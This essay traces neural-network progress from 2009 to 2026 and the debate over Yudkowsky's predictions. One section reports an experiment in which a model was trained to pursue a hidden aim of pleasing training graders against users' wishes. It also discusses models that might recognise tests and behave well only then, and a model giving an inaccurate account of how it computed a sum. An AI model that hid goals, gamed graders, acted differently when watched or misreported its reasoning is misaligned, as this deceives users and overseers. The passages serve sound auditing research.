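- He gave no probability or date for the "nightmare scenario" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book.

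## 2009 to 2026: neural networks take over, without a theory of intelligence

When Yudkowsky published these essays, the neural networks attracting the most attention could read handwritten digits. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped make backpropagation famous in 1986, had recently found a better way to train networks with several hidden layers. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), which he wrote with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, describes how to train such a network one layer at a time. The first layer learns which patterns are common in the images, and the second learns which patterns are common in the first layer's output. The digit labels are added only at the top, and a final stage adjusts all the weights together.

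Their network had about 1.7 million weights and misread 125 of the 10,000 digits in a standard test. The best backpropagation networks not tailored to the task misread about 150, and a support vector machine, a statistical method not modeled on the brain, misread about 140. A reader in 2008 could reasonably conclude that deep networks were one good method among several. Hinton's network also didn't fit the two camps. It was a Bayesian network, also called a "belief net", except for its top two layers, whose connections run in both directions.

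### Photographs, speech and emergency brakes

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, Yann LeCun recalls that he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio "rebranded" neural networks as deep learning about fifteen years earlier. Yudkowsky had attributed the popularity of neural networks to marketing, and the new name was more marketing, but the results soon mattered more. LeCun says that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every speech recogniser on a phone used a neural network.

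The 2012 ImageNet competition convinced most of the remaining doubters. Programs trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural-network system, later nicknamed AlexNet, whose five guesses all missed the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs. The next best entry, which relied on visual features designed by hand, missed it for 26.2%. Part of AlexNet's lead came from averaging several networks, but a single network would still have won easily, with an error rate of about 18%.

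AlexNet learned by backpropagation, which was decades old. Its builders also gave it a strong inductive bias by assuming that a visual pattern looks much the same wherever it appears. Each detector in the first layer covers a patch 11 pixels square in three colours, which takes 363 weights, and the network applies the same detector across the whole photograph. A single unit connected to every pixel would need 150,528 weights. LeCun had developed networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, in the late 1980s.

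A change in the hidden units also made deep networks easier to train. In backpropagation, each sigmoid layer multiplies the error signal by the slope of its curve, which is never more than 0.25. Over seven layers, those slopes alone can weaken the signal by a factor of more than 16,000. AlexNet's hidden units output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so an active unit has a slope of 1 and doesn't shrink the signal. On a smaller set of images, a network with these units reached a given accuracy six times as fast as one with older units.

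Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that faster cards and larger data sets would be enough to improve their results. Other groups also improved the design, and by 2015 a team at Microsoft had cut the error rate to 3.6% with networks up to 152 layers deep. Convolutional networks soon went into cars, and LeCun says automatic emergency brakes that use them have reduced frontal collisions by 40%.

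### The translator

Google replaced its statistical translator with a neural network in 2016, starting with Chinese to English. The old system had used Bayes' theorem to split the problem into two parts. The new one estimates the probability of a translation directly, one word at a time:

P(translation | original) = P(word 1 | original) × P(word 2 | word 1, original) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, original) × …

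This formula is an exact rule of probability and doesn't assume that words are independent. The network approximates the formula's factors. It had eight layers for reading the original and eight for writing the translation.

Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster, Zhifeng Chen and colleagues described the system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each pair of languages, and had people fluent in both languages score the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average scores were:

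| Direction | Old system | Neural network | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

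Wu and colleagues summarised this as a 60% cut in translation errors, but the last column measures how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the network closed. The sentences were also simple and stood alone, so the test couldn't show whether a whole article would read well. Even so, a network given no grammar rules beat a system built on ten years of careful statistical engineering in all six translation directions.

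Google's engineers still had to adjust the formula. Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so ranking by probability alone favours translations that are too short. The engineers added a correction for length and chose its size through testing, so Norvig's joke about haggling over the price would have applied to the new system too.

### The car, the robots and the program with gaps

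Stanley, the car that won the desert race for Thrun's team, tracked its own position with a Kalman filter, which is Bayesian updating for quantities whose errors follow a bell curve. Suppose the wheels and motion sensors put a car at 100 metres along the road, give or take 2, and a satellite reading puts it at 104, give or take 4. The filter weights each estimate by one over its squared error, here 4 to 1, and gets 100.8 metres, give or take 1.8, which is more precise than either source. The program did this arithmetic using descriptions of each sensor's behaviour that people had written.

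Learned models have since taken over much of the work between sensing and steering. *MotionLM* (2023), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, predicts traffic the way a language model predicts text. The network represents the possible movements of cars and pedestrians as a small vocabulary, and estimates the probability of each next movement from the scene and the movements so far. Waymo wrote in late 2025 that one large model now predicts what other road users will do, proposes paths for the car, and produces signals for checking those paths.

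Some systems still represent probability explicitly. One example is openpilot, a driver-assistance program whose code is public. In the 2025 versions, a neural network turns camera images into a planned path and attaches a margin of error to its predictions. A Kalman filter then combines the network's estimate of the car's motion with readings from motion sensors, and a second filter estimates properties of the car, such as how sharply it turns for a given movement of the wheel. Thrun's idea of representing uncertainty throughout the system therefore survives in parts of the program, although a network has replaced most of the hand-written models at its core.

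Brooks's side of that argument fared less well in its best example, the Roomba. In 2015 his former company iRobot gave it a camera and a map-building program, which the original design had done without. Robot football changed too. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which small humanoid robots learned to play one against one through trial and error in a simulator. They walked 181% faster than the same robots running a hand-written program and took 63% less time to get up after a fall. Their network maps sensor readings directly to joint movements, as Brooks would have liked, but gradient descent found the reflexes, so no programmer had to keep thousands of them from interfering with each other.

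Large general-purpose networks now control robots as well. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

Thrun's programming language CES looks more modern in this company than it did in 2008. Its use of gradient descent to fill gaps in the code now goes by the name of differentiable programming, which LeCun proposed in 2018 as a replacement for "deep learning". For instance, a programmer who knows some physics can write a car's braking distance as

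d = v² / (2a),

and leave the deceleration a for the computer to find. If the first guess is 5 metres per second squared, the formula gives 40 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second. The real car needs 50. The slope of d with respect to a is −v²/(2a²) = −8, so lowering a lengthens the distance, and repeated small steps bring a down to 4, which is correct. Modern tools calculate such slopes automatically for programs with billions of blanks.

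A large language model goes much further than Thrun's mail robot, since the hand-written structure is short and learning supplies nearly everything.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model begins as a network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. LeCun, one of the people who knew most about neural networks, told Manyika he was surprised that this simple kind of prediction worked so well. He had the right general idea, but for at least ten years he had hoped that a system would come to understand the world by predicting video, which turned out to be much harder.

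What the builders did have was a trend. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's average error falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computing power grow. The error here, called the loss, is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next). Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

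loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term stands for unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The other two shrink as the model and its data grow, but slowly. Doubling the number of weights cuts the second term by only about a fifth.

The formula implied that DeepMind should train smaller models on more text. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Using about the same computing power to train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens should give 1.94. The team built that model, Chinchilla, which scored 67.5% on a broad exam on which Gopher had scored 60%. The formula's exact constants are less reliable. When Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and colleagues refitted it to the same experiments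 in 2024, they got a first term of 1.82.

Yudkowsky judged a prediction by how shocked one could reasonably be if it failed. By that test, the scaling laws did much better than the analogy with the brain. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Its engineers would have had good reason to be surprised by a different number. But they had no theory that derived the scaling laws from an account of intelligence, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can write a sonnet or find a bug. The report also says that some abilities were still hard to predict.

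A measured trend can also end. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes the late-2024 headlines announcing that scaling was dead and the disappointment when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but argues that the race to train on ever more computing power was not over. The formula itself predicts slow returns, and it does not predict that users will notice progress with each doubling.

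### The Bitter Lesson and a reply from Brooks

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in seventy years of research, general methods that make use of more computation had won in the end, by a large margin. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had each built human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and others eventually overtook them with search or learning on a much larger scale. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers find the losing approach satisfying.

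Sutton and Yudkowsky both thought that typing in facts was a mistake, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Sutton considered the contents of minds hopelessly complex and wanted people to build only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. Yudkowsky wanted builders to understand what those methods would find.

Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks succeed partly because a person built in the assumption that objects look the same in different positions, and that people also design each network and collect its training data. He thought human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the job. AlexNet supports his point, since its shared detectors greatly reduced the number of weights it needed. But the assumption that patterns can appear anywhere is much more general than the knowledge that a bishop is worth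 about three pawns, and Sutton was mainly complaining about the second kind of knowledge.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. They still attributed between 60% and 95% of the improvement in language models to growth in computing power. New ideas mattered, including a few large ones such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But much of the progress came from spending more, and nobody had to find a general theory of intelligence first.

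### A brain's worth of computing

The first of the five proposals in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* was to run neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as a brain. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of the computing power needed to do what a brain does. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not enough, with 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ also plausible. A person of about thirty has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, an upbringing and an education take 10²⁴ operations.

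Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The comparison depends heavily on which estimate of the brain one accepts:

| Brain's operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |

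The largest run has passed the figure in every row, including the one Yudkowsky used when he mocked the argument. The machine estimates are also rough, but not rough enough to change this. Epoch AI calculates many of them by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. Where a company publishes too little, Epoch AI guesses from the model's test scores, and these guesses are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Larger runs than Grok 4 may well exist, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

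The dates are suggestive. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used about a third of 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 21 times 10²⁴, and by then ordinary people were using language models for a wide range of tasks. The networks of 2010 in Epoch AI's records used between 3.5 × 10¹⁴ and 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, at least eighteen million times fewer than 10²⁴. So if neural networks needed anywhere near as much computing as a brain does, the failures that Yudkowsky counted in 2008 were almost no evidence against them. He was right not to draw a conclusion from those failures.

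The proposal did not work as stated. GPT-4's builders followed scaling curves they had measured themselves and changed the design of the networks along the way, rather than matching a number from neuroscience and turning the machine on. The networks also needed far more text than a person does. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times what anyone hears and reads in thirty years, so the brain evidently has something that these networks lack and make up for with data.

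LeCun thinks they lack more than that. He says current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. He also says a pure language model has no search, so it doesn't compare possible courses of action before choosing one. He adds that builders already get around this by having a model generate many candidates and a second network pick the best. The car parts at Mercedes-Benz are slight evidence against his pessimism about current systems.

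These systems are general enough to help build their successors, whatever else they lack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the AI company Anthropic, which includes the figure that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. People built such systems without a theory of intelligence, which answers that part of Yudkowsky's argument.

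### How a network adds 36 and 59

People can train these systems without understanding them. In Yudkowsky's fable, someone proposes training neural networks to do arithmetic without finding out how they do it. This has since happened with language models, which learned to add because sums occur in their training text. Researchers had to work out afterwards how the models did it.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark investigated three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The models answered between 77% and 98% of sums with numbers below 100 correctly. Inside, they represent a number partly as a set of positions on circles, including one that goes round once every 100 and one that goes round once every 10. To add two numbers, a model in effect turns each circle by the first angle and then by the second:

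| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once every 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |
| Once every 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |

Consecutive whole numbers are 36° apart on the small circle but only 3.6° apart on the large one, so the small circle is much more reliable for finding the last digit. The large circle would be enough by itself if the model could read it without error. To check that the circles affect a model's answers, Kantamneni and Tegmark altered the positions inside a model and observed how its answers changed.

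*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a related division of labour in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of components estimates the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the textbook method of carrying the one. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, concludes from this case that language models are unreliable at explaining how they reach their answers. Their explanations come from the same training text as their answers, and nothing in that training rewards a model for describing its own components.

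These are real discoveries, but it took a great deal of work to explain how a model adds two-digit numbers. To trace the calculation, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million simpler components, whose meanings a person can often guess. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model was doing. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that neural networks "cannot easily be rendered non-opaque". That has held up so far, although the word "easily" matters, since researchers can now partly explain some of what a network does if they put in enough work.

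### What people mean by understanding

Some scholars reject the idea that nobody understands neural networks. Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel call it mysticism in a paper subtitled *Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism*. They argue that people designed and built these systems, know what they are for, and know the mathematics of every unit. They ask why, if we understand one unit, we should stop understanding when there are thousands. In their view, only the data that the network has stored remains unknown.

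Gyges accepts nearly all the premises. He is happy to call a language model glorified autocomplete, and he says people definitely understand its structure, training method and objective, since somebody had to write each of them down. But he says people don't understand the result of the training in any deep way. He compares saying that a network is just statistics to saying that a river is just water, which is true but doesn't help anyone who wants to know about a particular river.

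The XOR problem from the 1960s shows where the argument from single units goes wrong. One threshold unit can't compute XOR but three together can, and the same three with different weights compute something else. A person who understands a single unit perfectly still has to work out what the combination does. This takes a minute for three units, but nobody knows how to do it for hundreds of billions of weights, except for isolated pieces.

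Whether people understand a network well enough also depends on what they need the understanding for. If the story about the tanks is true, the researchers knew their network's mathematics and purpose and had every photograph. They understood it in all the ways that Guest and her colleagues list, but they still didn't know that the calculation found by training detected clouds, which was what the Army needed to know.

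Users often don't need such facts. Gyges points out that people drive cars and take medicines they don't understand in detail. He writes that not understanding a model becomes a problem when somebody has to verify that it will do what they want and not something else.

### Whether anyone can vouch for them

Researchers have tried to practise that kind of verification. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a secret aim, to do whatever the automatic graders used in training would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They gave the model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the aim within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed to find it.

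This is encouraging, and better than anything available in 2008. But the teams knew there was something to find, and people had planted it deliberately. An aim that nobody intended might be harder to recognise, particularly in a model capable enough to detect the audit.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with the company's actual models. It argues that severe misalignment, meaning that a model has harmful aims or tendencies its makers didn't want, is very unlikely to pervade those models without anyone knowing. Earlier models gave no sign of it, and tests of the finished models found none. Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training process both suggest it is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic says it could be wrong if its models have more hidden ability than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they get bigger.

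Only a small part of this resembles the assurance Yudkowsky had in mind, which comes from choosing a design one understands. Most of it is experience and testing, the kind of evidence that justified aspirin. Several independent lines of evidence are better than one, but these may not be independent. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would weaken the evidence from both the earlier models and the finished ones.

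METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

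Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave well. Their main reason weakens as models become more capable, and developers already know how to make them more capable.

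## 2016 to 2026: what Yudkowsky conceded, and the dispute over what he had predicted

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none. AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggested moves and evaluated positions, with a search through possible continuations. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that this was a sign that general AI was near, and that nobody should have taken Deep Blue's chess victory or driverless cars as one. He said he had named this sign beforehand, in private conversation, as a neural program doing far better at Go than expected from the trend.

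Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence "is not that complicated" and that current algorithms were getting at its foundations, but he didn't conclude that deep learning would be the last algorithm anyone needed. He thought the next sign might be a similar jump in machine programming, to tasks people had considered impossibly hard for AI. Language models have since made that jump. In September he wrote that AlphaGo's existence was "still blowing my mind", and he compared deep learning to a trillion spiders building nuclear weapons out of tissue paper.

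### The match against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, made fun of the professionals who thought they had spotted mistakes in AlphaGo's first games. AlphaGo is designed to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. So if a human thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, he wrote, we should conclude that the human was wrong. Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some strange moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying this partly invalidated the essay and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs".

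He had also made a prediction that one can check. During the first game he had tweeted that the result that would surprise him most was a win by three games to two. He thought that the range in which a machine is about as good as the best humans is narrow, so a program is usually far below it or far above it. AlphaGo won by four games to one. The players completed all five games, so the chances of each score are easy to work out:

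| Final score, whoever wins | If the players are equal | If one player wins each game 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6% | 59% |
| 4–1 | 31% | 33% |
| 3–2 | 63% | 8% |

The actual score was about equally likely whether Yudkowsky's view was right or wrong, so it is almost no evidence for his view, even though the score that would have surprised him most did not occur.

Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo supported him against Hanson, who had expected progress to come from many small pieces that companies would share or trade. DeepMind had already used a similar approach in a single program that learned to play dozens of Atari games. AlphaGo then overtook the established Go programs while borrowing little from them except a well-known search method. This is good evidence that one insight can replace a lot of detailed work, at least in games with fixed rules. Language models support Yudkowsky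 less. Hanson had complained that AI systems were "starved for content", and these models improved when their builders trained them on an enormous amount of it.

One account of what Yudkowsky believed in the next few years is unreliable. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of his, had described from memory what he told her about deep learning in a Facebook group. In January 2026 she found the old comments and added corrections to her posts, saying she had misremembered important details of her exchanges with him and with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. She told readers not to rely on her earlier account.

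### What he conceded in 2023

Yudkowsky made his clearest concession on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He recalled telling people that "stacking more layers of transformers" would not lead all the way to general AI. He said GPT-4 was already past the point he had expected this approach to reach, and that when that happens one ought to notice and say "oops". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. He had expected progress to need more discoveries comparable to the transformer.

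This concession can't be directly about the 2008 essays, though people often cite it that way. The prediction he took back was about one design, the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. He had therefore made it at most six years earlier, after AlphaGo had already alarmed him. The concession does show that he underestimated neural networks again, when he had much better evidence than in 2008.

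In a TED talk that year, he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and described them as inscrutable matrices that people nudge until they start working. His "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". By including zero, he now allowed that the existing methods might be enough.

### The 2025 book and its reviewer

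Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's thesis, which *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reproduces, is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The book describes AIs built with those techniques as "grown, not crafted", meaning that people run a training process and don't write the AI's behaviour themselves. The opacity Yudkowsky complained of in 2008 is therefore now central to his case.

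Clara Collier found this suspicious in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She wrote that Yudkowsky had been highly sceptical of neural networks for years, and she gave him credit for admitting the mistake. But she said the systems he had imagined in 2008 were hand-coded, and that today's differ from them in design, training and what they need to improve. She objected that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed".

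The complaint is only partly fair. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk already warned about trained systems, with examples such as the network that learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks. Its argument therefore doesn't have to change just because such systems succeeded. But Collier gave a specific reason why it might have to. The most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, which contains human values and ways of thinking. This makes it much more likely that a model can tell what people want. It doesn't settle whether the model will act accordingly, since the model that Marks and colleagues trained to pursue a hidden aim had also learned from human text.

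*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply from a fellow member of the "rationalist" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, called her review disappointing and preferred other reviews that had disagreed with the book without losing sight of the big picture. A commenter who was apparently Collier replied that she would accept the claim that there is an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die, but that she objected to the claim that no current plan can work. The two sides are therefore closer than the review suggests, and they differ mostly over how confident one can be.

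Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, defended Yudkowsky in the discussion under *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*. He said that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about which design would succeed, and that some of his guesses had been wrong but never mattered to the larger argument. Sabien compared this to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where you can easily predict that the program will win even though you can't predict its moves.

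That describes well how someone can predict an outcome correctly while being wrong about how it comes about. But people are confident in Stockfish because they have watched programs like it beat humans many times and know it plays to win. In 2016 Yudkowsky reasoned about AlphaGo in much the same way, treating its moves as whatever leads to victory, and it lost the next game. Superintelligence has no such record of games, and critics dispute whether it would be an opponent at all.

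### Whether the 2008 essays predict failure

Much of the dispute about the older essays took place in 2023, in comment threads on the forum where people now read them. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the harshest readings. He collected passages and asked how likely Yudkowsky would have been to write each one if he expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he didn't. They included the remarks about ageing hippies and the voodoo doll. In another, a builder announces that intelligence will emerge from his network because it is massively parallel like the brain, and Yudkowsky comments, "And nothing happens. Why should it?"

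Comparing hypotheses in this way is a sound method, and Yudkowsky would presumably approve of it. But there is a third hypothesis, that he had no firm view on whether networks would eventually work and was mainly irritated by the people selling them. Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

| What he expected of neural networks | Probability before reading | Chance that he would write such passages | Probability after reading |
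|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 33% | 5% | 5% |
| No firm view | 33% | 40% | 38% |
| Failure | 33% | 60% | 57% |

The passages almost rule out that Yudkowsky foresaw the success of deep learning, but they are much weaker evidence about whether he expected it to fail or hadn't decided.

Vaniver, a longtime commenter on the forum, defended Yudkowsky without claiming that he had foreseen it. Vaniver argued that "neural networks" in 2007 referred to a vague hope, with no method for building AlphaGo. The hard part, he said, was finding the right kind of network and computers fast enough to train it. He compared it to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions. He wrote that everybody had known for years that this was the next place to go, but nobody could write down an algorithm that did it well.

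AlexNet is a problem for this defence. It needed better hidden units and faster hardware, but its main ideas were more than twenty years old. Someone who took the enthusiasts' advice in 2007 and worked on larger neural networks would have been pursuing the approach that succeeded.

Turner and Vaniver also argued about a remark Yudkowsky made in the comments in 2008: "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." Vaniver pointed out that Yudkowsky was replying to someone who was defending Minsky and Papert's book, and that the same essay enthusiastically describes a robot controlled by a neural network. Turner replied that the second half of the sentence refers to other posts, so the dislike wasn't confined to that exchange. Another commenter added that the robot's builders understood each of its twenty or so neurons. Turner's side has the stronger argument, because Yudkowsky's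 enthusiasm for a network that people understood is no evidence that he expected much from networks they didn't understand.

Zack Davis, another commenter, thought Turner had misread the essays. Davis read Yudkowsky as dismissing people who were impressed by neural networks' likeness to the brain. On this reading, Yudkowsky meant that the likeness was no reason to expect success, not that networks would fail. Davis's best evidence was the conversation in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* with the man who admired neural networks. Yudkowsky objected to not knowing how the networks solve problems, when he could have said that they don't solve them.

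This fits *Failure By Analogy* well, as well as the passage in which Yudkowsky called the belief that one can build AI without understanding it "not necessarily false". It doesn't fit a sentence from *Failure By Affective Analogy*: "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't." The people who trained the first large language models hoped, but didn't know, that predicting text would lead to general abilities. If the sentence is taken literally, they should have failed. It was probably an exaggerated warning, but a defender who says so makes Davis's reading depend on taking the cautious sentences literally and the bold ones loosely.

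Another commenter tested the essays against the history of flight. Yudkowsky had written that someone who understands only that birds somehow fly will find it hard to build a flying machine, and needs the concept of lift. The Montgolfier brothers, who had seen fabric rise over a fire, believed that smoke rather than heat lifted their balloons, but the balloons flew anyway. Their theory was wrong, but they could build, test and try again, as the builders of neural networks could. The commenter anticipated the reply that the brothers had seen more than birds, and answered that this makes Yudkowsky's claim too weak to be interesting, since hardly anyone builds a machine after a single observation.

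According to a reply in the same thread that was more favourable to Yudkowsky, gradient descent does most of the building of a modern AI, and it needs vast amounts of data and computing power because it understands nothing. That agrees with his view that building without understanding takes a lot of resources. This is a weaker claim than that building without understanding won't work, and he had already allowed for it in 2008, when he wrote that better hardware reduces the understanding a builder needs.

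### Safety, timing and the alternatives

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was early to argue that larger networks would keep getting better, offered a third account, in which Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks can work. Yudkowsky's main objection was that they were black boxes, which would be extremely hard to make safe enough to trust with great power. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky was wrong about the timing, but so was nearly everyone else who looked at neural networks then, including Gwern himself. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had little to show beyond winning contests to read handwritten digits. Gwern made an exception for DeepMind's Shane Legg, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but noted that Legg relied partly on neuroscience that has since had little influence on the leading systems.

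The 2008 chapter, with its "nightmare scenario", supports the safety part of Gwern's account. The support for the timing part is less complete. When Yudkowsky told Fridman what he had got wrong, he described how far one approach could go, which he could have misjudged without predicting a date. His January 2016 comment that deep learning in particular might not be the final algorithm was also about how far an approach could go. Gwern's account works best if Yudkowsky expected neural networks to succeed only after several more discoveries, since those would have taken more time.

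Jacob Cannell, who calls himself a "connectivist", replied that the appeal to safety doesn't help much if no other approach ever had a chance. Nobody has shown that designs one can analyse can't reach general intelligence, but nobody has built one that did since 2008. Cannell blamed "groupthink" among Yudkowsky's readers, some of whom in his view still learned about AI from the old essays and not from the research on deep learning. Gwern rejected this, and thought he had done better than Yudkowsky because he followed that research more closely and kept a list of cases where larger networks performed better. Cannell's own history supports Gwern. Cannell dated his crucial change of mind to somewhere between 2010 and 2014, so in 2008 he would apparently have been among the people who were wrong about timing.

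Cannell also saw a bet against neural networks in what Yudkowsky did, since MIRI hired people trained in mathematics and philosophy and mostly ignored neuroscience and early deep learning. In a 2016 comment on *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a reader had already written that Yudkowsky was probably wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

Yudkowsky explained the logic in MIRI's papers differently, saying the institute never assumed that an AI would be a logic program. When a problem is too confusing to attack whole, researchers can assume away every major obstacle but one. MIRI used first-order logic, knowing that it describes the real world badly, to isolate the question of how an AI that rewrites itself could trust the new version. This is a normal way to do theory, so the use of logic is weak evidence of what he expected other people to build.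 MIRI's hiring is better evidence, because an institute that expected neural networks to arrive soon would have had good reason to hire somebody who could study them. Cannell thought MIRI's research had only a very small chance of success but was still a reasonable bet for one team, in case the connectivists were wrong.

### Moravec's date

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, brought up the record of the people Yudkowsky had laughed at. Vaniver had remarked that if the conventional wisdom of 2007 had been "we need faster computers", it would have looked pretty good. Christiano replied that this more or less was the conventional wisdom. He argued that anyone who thinks neural networks resemble brains will naturally expect human-like abilities from networks about as large as a human brain, and he thought this common view had aged quite well.

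The argument was about a forecast by Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose book *Mind Children* (1988) estimated when computers would match the brain. In a later essay on such forecasts, Yudkowsky used Moravec as his first example of failure and wrote that Moravec had predicted human-level AI for 2010. Christiano couldn't find that prediction in the book. Moravec did expect a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by about 2010, but the heading of the relevant section gives forty years for human equivalence, which means 2028. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky had put words in Moravec's mouth, and Cannell called it a blatant misquotation.

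The two dates are for different machines. According to Cannell, Moravec thought that progress depends on the computing power most researchers have, usually about one personal computer, which would match the brain much later than a supercomputer would. Christiano also pointed out that a network has to run a huge number of times during training, so matching the brain's speed isn't enough to train one quickly. A computer as fast as a brain would need thirty years to put a brain-sized network through thirty years of experience. To finish in three months, it would have to be 120 times as fast. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, that takes about ten more years, so a supercomputer as fast as the brain in 2010 would suggest a trained network around 2020.

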